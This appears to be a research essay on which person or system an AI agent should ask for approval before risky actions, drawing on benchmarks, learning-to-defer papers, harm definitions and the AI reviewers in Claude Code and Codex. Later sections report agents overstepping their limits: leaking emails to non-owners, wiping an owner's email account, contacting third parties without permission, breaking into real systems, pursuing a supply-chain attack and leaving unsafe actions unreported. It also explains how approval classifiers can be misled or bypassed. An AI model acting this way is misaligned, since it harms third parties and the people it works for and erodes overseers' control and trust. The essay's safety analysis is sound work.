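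The best of the 26 models were very good at choosing instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9%. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5%, but its successor GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4%. GPT-5.2 mainly erred by leaving out valid instructions, accepting fewer than half of them.

Models met fewer of the requirements when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. Confusion about authority doesn't explain all of the drop. In a follow-up with four models, Yang and colleagues presented the most senior users' requests on their own, so the models had no conflict to resolve. Two of the weaker models improved, by 5.8 and 11 points, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7.1 points worse.

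In another follow-up, closer to ownership-based routing, the researchers gave the highest authority to the users with the most junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models performed about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it still relied partly on the titles. An agent that does the same might defer to a vice-president of marketing when the company's records name a junior engineer as the table's owner.

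In another Muses-Bench test, a list of authorised people, not their rank, determines who may see a protected resource such as a salary database. Some unauthorised users falsely claim to have permission. GPT-5.6 Sol had a privacy score of 99.9% for keeping the information from unauthorised users, but gave authorised users what they asked for only 60.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 84.1% of the time, but its privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round of conversation to 91.1% in the tenth. The first weakness might lead an agent to reject a valid approval, and the second might lead it to eventually accept a false one. In the third test, the agent has to work out whom to ask. It arranges a meeting, and in half the scenarios it must find out about constraints that the participants haven't yet mentioned. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. But the agent is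 asking for information, and none of the three tests requires it to choose who should give permission for an action. All the scenarios are synthetic.

### Enforcing authority outside the model

If a company has already decided who may do what, it doesn't need a language model to keep track of those permissions. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) put ordinary software around the model to enforce permissions and precedence. Before the model runs, the software looks up what each user may see. It then ranks the instructions and prepares a separate plan for each user. A separate model call writes each user's reply, using only that user's history. A final check replaces any reply that contains a secret its recipient may not see.

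On the Muses-Bench access test, this raised the privacy score to 100% for all four models that Fan and colleagues tried. The share of authorised users who got the information they were entitled to also rose, from 59.7% to 98.9% with a DeepSeek model and from 25.7% to 58.9% with a GPT model. In the instruction test, the GPT model's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 91.2% when requests were compatible and from 30.9% to 78.1% when they conflicted.

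The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks, because the final check blocks any reply containing an item on a list of secrets, and the test counts only those items as leaks. A secret reworded in a way the list doesn't cover could pass both. The instruction test has a similar overlap, because the software runs the scoring checks itself and lets the model correct its failures. But those corrections account for only 7.9 points of the GPT model's 48.9-point gain, so most of the gain came from separating the users and deciding in advance which instructions take precedence.

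Fan and colleagues' work is encouraging for approval requests. Once a company has specified who may approve exports from the contact table, software can hold an export until that person approves it, and persuasion in the conversation can't change who that person is. An expected loss is harder to protect from persuasion because a person or program has to estimate it for each action. However, Fan and colleagues started with a complete list of permissions, which many companies would have to write.

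### Whose authority Claude is meant to recognise

Companies that develop models also have to decide whose instructions count. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It recognises three types of principal, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but this is "not a strict hierarchy". Users have some entitlements that operators can't override, and Claude may refuse even Anthropic if it asks for something unethical.

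In the mailing, the company would be the operator and the marketing employee the user. The constitution tells Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", which seems to cover the wording of the offer but not the customers' contact details. Operators can widen or narrow what users may do, and can tell Claude to believe what users say about their jobs. A company could therefore give different users authority over different areas, for example by telling Claude to accept a finance manager's approval for discounts and a privacy officer's for exports.

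The customers are not principals, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the wellbeing of non-principals without acting on their behalf. When Claude negotiates for someone, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". By analogy, Claude might warn the marketing employee about the risk of a leak, or refuse to take part in something seriously harmful, but the customers wouldn't be entitled to give it instructions because they bear that risk. This position is much closer to the authority rule than to the expected-loss rule.

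The constitution also applies to approvals that reach Claude indirectly. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information and not as instructions from a principal. The same goes for instructions in an email or document. If another copy reports that finance has approved the discount, Claude has evidence of an approval but hasn't received one from finance.

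Claude should also be more cautious about unverified messages that would loosen its limits than about those that would tighten them. If the user pastes in a message that claims to come from the operator, Claude can follow it when it asks for more care, but should otherwise trust it no more than it trusts the user. So Claude can stop the mailing because of an unverified "no", but shouldn't start it on the basis of an unverified "yes". Anthropic intends Claude to behave this way, though the constitution acknowledges that it may not always do so.

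### Where the two rules pick different people

For many actions, it makes no difference whether the agent looks for authority or for the largest expected loss.

| Action | Person with authority | Party at risk | Same approver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the requester's own files | Requester | Requester | Yes |
| Sending the discount offers | Finance manager | Finance | Yes |
| Exporting the contact table, if its owner controls exports | Database engineer | Customers | No |
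| Exporting the contact table, if a privacy officer controls exports to outsiders | Privacy officer | Customers, with the privacy officer as proxy | Yes |
| Restarting a service that another team relies on | Service owner | The other team | Often not |

Both rules send discount requests to finance because the company has made finance responsible for the money it would lose. They send the export request to different people when the company has made an engineer responsible for a table whose contents could hurt others. The engineer can tell whether the export will work and whether it will slow the database down, but may lose nothing if the contact details leak.

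The engineer is still a better choice than the marketing employee in one respect. Marketing gains from the campaign and so has a reason to approve it, while the engineer gains nothing either way. This meets Fama and Jensen's requirement that initiation be separate from ratification, but their other requirement, monitoring, may be missing. If nobody ever asks the engineer about leaks, approving every export is easiest. If the company treats a leak as the engineer's failure, the engineer has something to lose and so a reason to look harder, although a blemish on a performance review is much smaller than £800,000 of harm to customers.

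If the decision moved up to a senior executive, the executive could weigh the campaign's benefits against its losses, which a proxy concerned only with the customers would not do. This works only if the executive counts everyone's losses. The company's own expected loss, for marketing and finance together, is £6,100. An executive who counted only that would also approve a campaign worth £7,000, which would leave the company £900 better off but the company and its customers together £7,100 worse off. Giving a privacy officer the right to refuse exports would mean the customers' £8,000 expected loss was considered again, but under the authority rule the customers can't appoint that officer.

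## The case for asking the best judge, human or machine

One view is that an approval request should go to whoever is most likely to decide correctly without too much delay or expense, regardless of what they stand to lose. The best judge could be an engineer, a lawyer or another AI model. For example, a privacy officer may be the right person to ask if they make fewer mistakes about data exports than anyone else, even if the customers didn't appoint them.

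### Choosing among several reviewers

Computer scientists study this choice under the name "learning to defer". A system receives a case and either decides it alone or passes it to an expert. With several experts available, it picks the reviewer j with the lowest value of

bⱼ + K × eⱼ(x)

Here bⱼ is the cost of asking reviewer j, K is the cost of a wrong decision, and eⱼ(x) is the probability that j gets case x wrong. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) scores experts in essentially this way, with separate costs for an error and a consultation.

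Suppose a wrong decision about the mailing's export costs £10,000 on average, whether the mistake is approving or rejecting it. This figure and the others are invented.

| Reviewer | Cost of asking | Chance of a wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | £0 | 25% | £2,500 |
| Marketing employee | £5 | 20% | £2,005 |
| Database engineer | £40 | 12% | £1,240 |
| AI reviewer | £1 | 8% | £801 |
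| Privacy officer | £150 | 5% | £650 |

The request goes to the privacy officer. If a mistake cost only £1,000, it would go to the AI reviewer instead, at £81 against the officer's £200. The two are about equal when a mistake costs £5,000. The cost of a mistake, K, can include harm to the customers, but that doesn't give the customers any special claim to be asked.

The rule also considers who would answer, which a simple confidence threshold does not. An unsure agent gains nothing by asking someone who is even more likely to be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared learning to defer with "rejection learning", in which a model passes on cases without considering who will decide them. The model that learned to defer was more accurate at every rate of deferral because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate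 Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani and colleagues, 2021) studied how to choose among several experts. Verma and colleagues later showed that a common training method could produce "probabilities" with no upper limit, and that an alternative kept them within bounds.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives that when all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the system should defer to the human if the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. A human can outperform even a perfectly trained model by knowing something the model doesn't.

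It may be better to ask for the missing information than to hand over the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four diagnoses is correct. The model knows only one fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the doctor knows only the other, from the patient's history. If all four combinations are equally common, either alone would be right half the time, but together they would always be right. For the export, the engineer may know which columns the mailing service would receive, and the privacy officer may know what its contract allows. Sending the request to the better judge of the two could produce a worse decision than letting one consult the other.

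### Learning who is good at what

The hard part is estimating eⱼ(x), the chance that a particular reviewer gets a particular case wrong. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) train a model on cases for which they have both the right answer and each expert's answer. The model gives each expert a separate score, the estimated probability that the expert is right about the case. Training raises the score when the expert was right and lowers it when the expert was wrong, regardless of how the others did. The system decides alone unless some expert's score exceeds its confidence in its own answer.

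Keeping the scores separate protects specialists. An earlier method, PiCCE, rewards only the highest-ranked of the experts who got a case right and lowers the others' scores, even though they were right too. An expert who starts slightly behind can therefore fall further behind. In a synthetic test by Montreuil and colleagues, their method chose a rare specialist with probability 0.994 on cases that the specialist and a rival both got right, while PiCCE never did. Similarly, if an engineer handled most of a privacy officer's cases well, a company's system could stop asking the officer about the rest.

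On small photographs labelled by real people, the new method was 96.2% accurate, compared with about 89% for the model alone. But "expert 3" could be a different person on each photograph, so the result doesn't show that the system can learn an individual's strengths.

Dang and colleagues study a more realistic situation, in which the system finds out only whether the reviewer it asked was right. They tested the system on news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts who each knew two categories and guessed at random on the others. If the categories were equally common, each expert would be right 62.5% of the time. That average is useless for routing because it combines 100% accuracy on half the stories with 25% on the other half. In the hardest version, the experts' specialities and availability changed over time, but the system still mostly sent stories to experts who classified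 them correctly.

To keep learning, their system sometimes picks an option at random. This is fine for sorting news stories, but with exports it would mean deliberately sending some requests to people who seem to be worse judges.

Accuracy also varies with workload. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include the human's cumulative workload when deciding whether to defer, while *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses the expert's recent results. If fatigue raised the privacy officer's error rate in the table from 5% to just over 6.5%, the AI reviewer would become the better judge.

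All of this requires many labelled decisions. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask when a company can release an AI's answers without an expert checking each one. Experts first judge a sample of answers, and their judgments determine the minimum score an answer needs from an automatic verifier to be released. On questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the share of answers released rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as expert judgments accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

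The kind of test Cho and Sun use would require 59 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that even a single release rule had an error rate below 5%. A company that exports its contact table twice a month would need almost two and a half years to collect 59 decisions for testing one reviewer.

### From single answers to agents

Most learning-to-defer research concerns one-off classifications. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that timing matters more for agents, because an irreversible action can remove the options a human would have had. The privacy officer can do much more before the contact details leave the company than after. An agent that waits to ask might get better evidence about whether it needs help, but it might also take the irreversible step before asking.

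Several systems have adapted the idea to agents. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a cheap model does the work, and a learned controller decides when advice from a stronger model is worth the cost. The agents in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) can adopt a human expert's solution and later learn from it. In both systems, agents consult experts for advice or answers rather than for permission to act.

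*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to approval routing. Its design puts a gate in front of each irreversible action and specifies what the reviewer must be qualified to do. A learning-to-defer method could choose whether to resolve the gate through new human review, an earlier decision or an automatic rule. But the paper doesn't test such a method, and its design doesn't specify which qualified person to ask.

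### The cheapest cost avoider

Accident law provides an older argument for considering people other than the victim. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that, within the limits set by justice, the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. For example, a pedestrian usually suffers more than a driver in a collision, but it may be much easier for the driver to slow down than for pedestrians to stay off the road.

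The customers on the mailing list are in a similar position. They have the most to lose from a leak but can do little to prevent one. The privacy officer could delete phone numbers and postal addresses from the export before it goes out. If that took £20 of work and reduced the harm from a leak by three-quarters, it would cut the customers' expected loss by £6,000.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed a test even closer to the best-judge view. In a 1972 article, they asked which party was in the best position to compare the costs of an accident with the costs of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The ability to act matters for approval requests because a reviewer who notices unnecessary phone numbers in the export can't remove them if the screen offers only "approve" and "deny".

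The legal argument applies only partly here, because Calabresi's rule shifts the loss as well as the decision. The driver has a reason to slow down because he will have to pay for an accident. A skilled privacy officer doesn't gain a similar reason to be careful just by being sent a request. The argument from accident law is strongest when the company changes both who decides and who pays. For example, if the company had to compensate customers for leaks and took the money from the privacy office's budget, the officer would be both the best judge and someone with a lot to lose.

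### When the reviewer is a machine

An AI reviewer can be the best choice under the formula even if it makes more mistakes than a careful human, because it costs little to ask and is always available. Two widely used coding agents already use AI reviewers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier model that replaces most approval prompts in the company's coding agent. The classifier is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's tests, it caught more dangerous commands than people did.

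Some tool calls never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules that allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same evidence again, reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's test of an early version on 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the second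 stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This stops the agent from influencing the classifier by arguing for an approval, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. So even a reviewer chosen for its judgment needs an accurate account of what people have authorised.

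When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. The user can also approve the blocked action so Claude can retry it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

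OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and what it can reach over the network. With *Auto-review*, when the agent wants to do something outside the sandbox that would normally need the user's approval, the request goes to a second agent instead. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that they separated the two agents because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to judge the action.

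In an illustration with 10,000 actions, Codex takes 9,280 inside the sandbox and sends 720 to the reviewer, which approves 713. Of the seven denials, four lead Codex to a safer alternative and three make it stop and ask the user.

Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can occasionally look things up. This should help it find out, for example, whether a file belongs to someone else, but it also gives the agent or a hostile web page more chances to mislead it. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex ends the current turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

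Neither product estimates whether the user would be a better judge than the machine. Both return to the user when the agent is stuck or a rule requires it. Users may well be able to explain what they meant, but the number of blocked actions isn't evidence that users understand the danger.

They also still return to the requester. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent finds a job with a similar name and tries to delete it. Auto mode blocks this partly because the job may belong to someone else, but it has no step for finding and asking that person. Auto mode might also block the export of the contact table as a leak of sensitive data. The marketing employee could then leave auto mode and approve the export at an ordinary prompt. A company can restrict this by writing its own rules, but it would have to anticipate the problem.

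### Correct by whose standard?

A reviewer can be excellent at predicting leaks without knowing what a leak would mean to the people affected. The privacy officer may correctly conclude that the export is lawful and the mailing service secure, but won't know about the customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. A defender of the best-judge view can reply that this customer is the better judge of what a leak would mean to them. The defender would then recommend asking the party at risk, or at least getting information from them, because of what they know and not because they have a right to decide.

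A deeper problem is that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer. Dang and colleagues write that expert reliability can be assessed only "relative to a consistent source of truth". News stories have agreed categories, but exports are harder to score even when everyone agrees on the aim. An export with a 1% chance of leaking will probably turn out fine, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the reviewer was right to approve it. If the reviewer refuses, nobody finds out what would have happened.

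More data won't settle a dispute about whose interests count. The £7,000 campaign, for example, would leave the company slightly better off at its customers' expense. Approving it is correct if only the company's money counts, but a mistake if the customers' losses count too. Two equally skilled reviewers could disagree about every such campaign, and each would have a perfect record by their own standard.

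Cho and Sun explicitly define an answer as correct if it meets the human expert's standard, so a system trained on marketing managers' judgments would learn to satisfy marketing managers. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that disagreement with recorded human decisions is a proxy and "not a measure of correctness".

The companies' tests partly use the requester's standard. To check that Auto-review wouldn't get in the way, Trębacz and colleagues measured how often it approved actions that users had approved. Anthropic took some of its 52 cases of overstepping from sessions in which an employee had denied the action. Both are sensible ways to test whether a coding agent does what its user wants. But if the marketing employee's approvals counted as the correct answers, a reviewer that blocked the export to protect the customers would be marked wrong.

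## Can an agent tell whose domain is at stake?

A reviewer can protect the customers only if somebody has noticed that they are at risk. Under the expected-loss rule, the agent must notice this before the mailing goes out. Company records contain some of the information it needs, but not most of it.

### Looking up the owner

The easiest method is to look up the resource by name in a record of who is responsible for it. Many software teams keep a code-owner file, which pairs folders of code with the people who review changes to them. A data catalogue lists the owners of a company's tables and often labels how sensitive each table is. For the mailing, the agent looks up the contact table and finds the database engineer. Ordinary software can do this almost instantly and will give the same answer every time.

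When an agent looks up who owns a resource, the typical error is finding the wrong kind of person, such as an engineer who would lose nothing in a leak. Lookups also fail when the owner has changed jobs, or when nobody registered the resource, as with a spreadsheet that marketing copied from a table last year.

Sensitivity labels help a little. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes scoring the risk of an agent's tools from asset records and from labels such as Public, Internal and Confidential. An agent can infer from a "Confidential" label that a leak would matter to somebody, but not to whom. A company could fix much of this problem by adding a catalogue field that lists the people a leak would hurt and the person who answers for them. Someone would have to fill it in for every table, but could do so in advance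 and without a deadline. The agent could then look up the customers as easily as it finds the engineer.

### Tracing the effects

A catalogue describes resources, but the harm depends on what the agent does with them. Counting the customers in the contact table endangers nobody, while copying the table to another company might. To tell these actions apart, the agent needs the exact arguments of the proposed action, the current access permissions, the recipients and a map of the dependencies between systems.

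The agent then traces who the action would affect. It checks who would gain access to the data. Here, the mailing service's staff would, so the customers whose details they would hold are affected. It also checks who will receive something and which systems use what it is about to change. The discount codes go into the billing system, so finance is affected too.

A dry run can replace some of this reasoning. The agent runs the action on a copy of the data, or with the last step switched off, and records what would have changed. This might show that the export contains phone numbers the mailing doesn't need, or that the emails offer 50% off instead of 15%. Finding the wrong discount could also change who should approve the request, because finance's £6,000 expected loss comes entirely from that kind of mistake.

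Tracing can also show whether someone could undo the damage. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system with a map of how an agent's tools relate. If one tool reverses another's effect, the link between them scores its full weight, w. If it only compensates for the effect, as a refund might for a wrong charge, the link scores w × (1 − loss), where "loss" is the part the compensation doesn't repair. An effect outside the system scores 0, and so does one that permanently uses something up. The export would score 0 because deleting the company's copy of the file wouldn't retrieve the mailing service's copy. If the agent had damaged the table itself, a backup might repair everything from the engineer's point of view.

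The method typically errs by missing consequences that fall outside the dependency map. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the preparations for its experiments. The team asked an agent to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the address returned an error. The agent then found the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known AI safety test, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. This got the OpenAI account behind the agent flagged and blocked, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. A dependency map would have shown only some downloads of public files.

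### Having a model list who could be hurt

A language model can suggest effects that no map contains. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that does this in detail to decide whether a chatbot should answer a prompt. A model first lists the stakeholders, or everyone the answer might affect. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that could harm them and the effects of each action. It then rates each effect's likelihood (Low, Medium or High) and severity (on four levels), and labels whether the effect would happen immediately or later. The system does the same for benefits.

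It then converts the labels to weights and adds up the results:

H = sum over stakeholders, actions and effects of (action type × likelihood × severity × immediacy)

Benefits count as negative, and a total above zero means the prompt is unsafe. A routing system could use the same list but compute a separate total for each stakeholder, then send the request to the one with the highest total.

The lists are reasonable but far from dependable. Li and colleagues trained a small model to write them and asked paid annotators to judge individual entries. Among ratings that gave an opinion, 76.5% accepted the model's stakeholders, 73.4% its likelihoods of harm and only 54.4% its harmful effects. The annotators judged only entries already on the lists and couldn't add missing stakeholders. For routing, a missing stakeholder is worse than an implausible one, because an agent can't request approval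 from someone it hasn't identified.

The number of stakeholders listed also varied widely between models. For harmful prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro named 10.7 on average, GPT-4o 13.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22, though even a long list may still leave some out. These models are old now, and current ones may do much better.

SafetyAnalyst's likelihood labels would be useless for the mailing. "Low" covers anything under 30%, so it would apply equally to the 1% chance of a leak, the 5% chance of annoying recipients and the 10% chance of a wrong discount. When Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 prompts marked harmful or benign, low-likelihood effects ended up with almost no weight, so the system would treat an £800,000 leak as close to irrelevant. An agent needs numerical probabilities, though a model can write "1%" with no more evidence than it had for "Low".

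Newer systems apply parts of this method to agents. Jha and colleagues used language models to read records of agents' actions, pick out unsafe behaviour, and label its severity and whether it could be undone. But they did this after the agents had acted, when much of the effect was already in the record. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the risk of a tool call before the agent makes it, though it gives a single total rather than a loss for each party.

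### Harm compared with what?

All of these methods need a definition of loss. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm as the amount by which a person ends up worse off than they would have been if the agent had taken some default action. Before the agent acts, the expected harm to party i is the average, over everything that might happen, of

max(0, Uᵢ(default) − Uᵢ(action))

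Uᵢ is the party's utility, a number that measures how well off they are. The formula compares the two actions in the same circumstances and counts a negative difference as zero. Richens and colleagues apply it to one person, so a routing system would apply it to each party separately.

"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived, since half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. An agent can't detect this difference from survival rates alone, so it also needs a causal model, which describes what would have happened to the same patients otherwise.

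The formula gives a sensible result even if the customers as a group save £10,000 by using the offer, which is more than their £8,000 expected loss from a leak. Comparing averages would leave them £2,000 better off and apparently not at risk. But there is a 1% chance that the list leaks, in which case they lose £800,000 and still save £10,000, leaving them £790,000 worse off. The formula therefore gives an expected harm of £7,900, so they remain the party at risk.

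Richens and colleagues use this figure to help an agent choose an action. They subtract λ times the harm from the action's utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent should avoid causing harm. The routing rule would use the figure only to choose the approver.

Choosing the default is harder. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using "no treatment" as the default action because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. The same problem arises if the contact details have already leaked and an agent proposes not to tell the customers. If doing nothing is the default, staying silent counts as harming no one, so the agent has nobody to ask for approval.

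Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, which is a level of wellbeing that the person can reasonably expect. If an action causes outcome o, and a different action would have led to o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

One definition of harm takes the largest value over the available alternatives. For example, a diner owes a $100 restaurant bill where a 20% tip is customary, but has only $5 in cash and can't get more. Leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the most the waiter could have received. Under the same definition, silence about a leak is a harm if customers can reasonably expect to hear about it.

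With recovery as the default, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 1 now causes harm because some patients who die under it would have survived under treatment 2. Treatment 1 is preferable under both definitions, but in other cases the choice of definition could change who counts as harmed. In their companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the right default.

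That disagreement could decide who gets the request for the mailing. Suppose that without the campaign, the company would have sent the same customers a newsletter through its usual mailing firm, which has a 0.9% chance of leaking the list. The new firm's 1% chance adds only 0.1 percentage points, or £800 of expected loss, so finance becomes the party at risk. But if leaks at the two firms are independent, the formula from Richens and colleagues gives £7,928, because when the new firm leaks, the usual one almost always would not have, so the customers would still get the request. The £800 seems the better guide here because the customers' overall exposure has barely changed, but an agent can't get that from the formula alone.

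Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take a related approach in which harm to others means reducing what they can achieve later. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A value function, V(s), gives the total reward that somebody can expect from situation s onwards. At the end of a task, the acting program receives an extra reward based on how well placed the others are. In one version, each value function contributes

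min(V(end), V(start))

The program therefore loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains none for leaving them better off. Other versions give each person a separate weight or consider only whoever is worst off. A routing system could send the approval request to the party whose value fell the most between the start and the end.

This method would detect harms that an ownership record misses. In the paper's example, a worker in a simulated workshop borrows a tool and carries it around all shift. Nothing breaks, but the others can't work. Restarting a service that another team relies on has much the same effect. But the method assumes that the program has a set of possible value functions for the others and a probability for each. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues could supply these for a small grid world, but nobody has them for 40,000 customers.

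### Why a risk score is not enough

A company might hope to avoid all this by scoring how dangerous each action is. Fleming and colleagues propose a design in which a language model acts as a judge of what an agent may do. The agent submits a goal, and the judge works out which tools and permissions it needs. It then calculates a risk score R from the tools' individual scores, for example by taking the highest, and estimates its own uncertainty v between 0 and 1. The request goes to a human if

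R > the risk threshold, or v > the uncertainty threshold

In one of their scenarios, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has a score of 7.0. R is the higher score, 9.5, which exceeds its threshold of 8.0. The judge's uncertainty is 0.75, which exceeds its threshold of 0.6, and a security analyst reviews the plan. The calculation leaves out the people who depend on the database and can't work while it is offline.

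The design sends every escalated request to a security officer. That could be a good choice if the company wants the best judge of security, but the score isn't used to choose the reviewer. Another action with a score of 9.5 might endanger finance or the customers, and it would still go to a security officer. The tools' scores also reflect how critical each tool is to the business, so harm to outsiders counts only if the business has included it.

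The paper's low-risk scenario is a little worrying for the mailing. An agent reads new sales leads from a customer database (score 3.0) and posts a count of them to a company chat channel (score 2.0). The judge's uncertainty is 0.10, and the request passes without human approval. Exporting the contact table also means reading customer records and sending data elsewhere. If R is the highest individual score, combining two low-scoring steps can't raise it, even though the combination exposes the customers. A capable judge might notice the problem and report high uncertainty, but Fleming and colleagues present no experiments showing how often it would.

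CASEL's controller uses a more detailed measure, multiplying the probability that a tool call fails by the harm a failure would do. The estimate of harm starts from a fixed severity for the tool, which reflects factors such as data sensitivity and the transfer of money. It also depends on the number of records, the amount involved and how hard the action is to undo. If the result is above a threshold, the controller doesn't let the agent simply go ahead. The safer options available depend partly on whether the action is reversible.

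An optional running total of accepted risk could trigger extra checks when someone splits a risky job into many small ones. But like Fleming and colleagues' score, the total doesn't show whose losses are accumulating. Either design would have to keep a separate total for each party in order to choose an approver.

### Do agents pay attention to other people?

Even an agent with good information may respond mainly to whoever is talking to it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner, but 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

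The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One researcher invented an urgent technical problem and got an agent to hand over 124 email records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email, but sent the whole email when asked, including the number and bank and medical details.

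That refusal shows the agent could recognise the danger when the request named it. The same failure might occur with the mailing. An agent may object to "send 40,000 people's private details to another company" but accept "export the contact table to the mailing service", though both describe the same action.

In a separate case, the agent that handed over the 124 email records had agreed to keep a researcher's password secret. It had no tool for deleting the email containing it, so at the researcher's request it reset its own email setup. The owner lost a working email account, and the reset didn't protect the secret because the original message was still on the provider's server. The agent double-checked with the researcher before acting, but not with the owner, who had more to lose.

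Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent account of whom they serve, whom they might affect and what they owe each party. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". The researchers were looking for failures and reported case studies, so the study can't show how common these failures are. It also used models from early 2026. The agents resisted some of the researchers' attempts, and one refused to forge an email even after the researcher insisted that nobody would be hurt.

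Jha and colleagues found that agents can behave unsafely even when no one pressures them. They gave agents ordinary tasks and introduced errors such as missing files. In one test, the agents had to open a file at a web address that named a researcher, and the address returned an error. Four agent systems took this test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model. One contacted third parties without authorisation in 65 of 120 runs, OpenAI's Codex did so in 40, a third system in eight and a fourth in none, so the software around the model evidently matters a great deal. Across all the tests with errors, about 65% of runs included unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, and the agents didn't report half of it to the user.

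Agents sometimes misjudge danger and sometimes disregard it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on several incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In a separate incident in July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations without permission. One model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on.

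Better information could help an agent that misjudges the danger, but it won't stop one that recognises a harm and carries on. The second problem is a good reason to have a separate model, with no task to finish, estimate who an action would hurt and how much. Ordinary software could then hold the action and send the approval request to the party with the largest expected loss. This would also make it harder for an agent to steer the request to someone likely to approve it by adjusting its own estimates.

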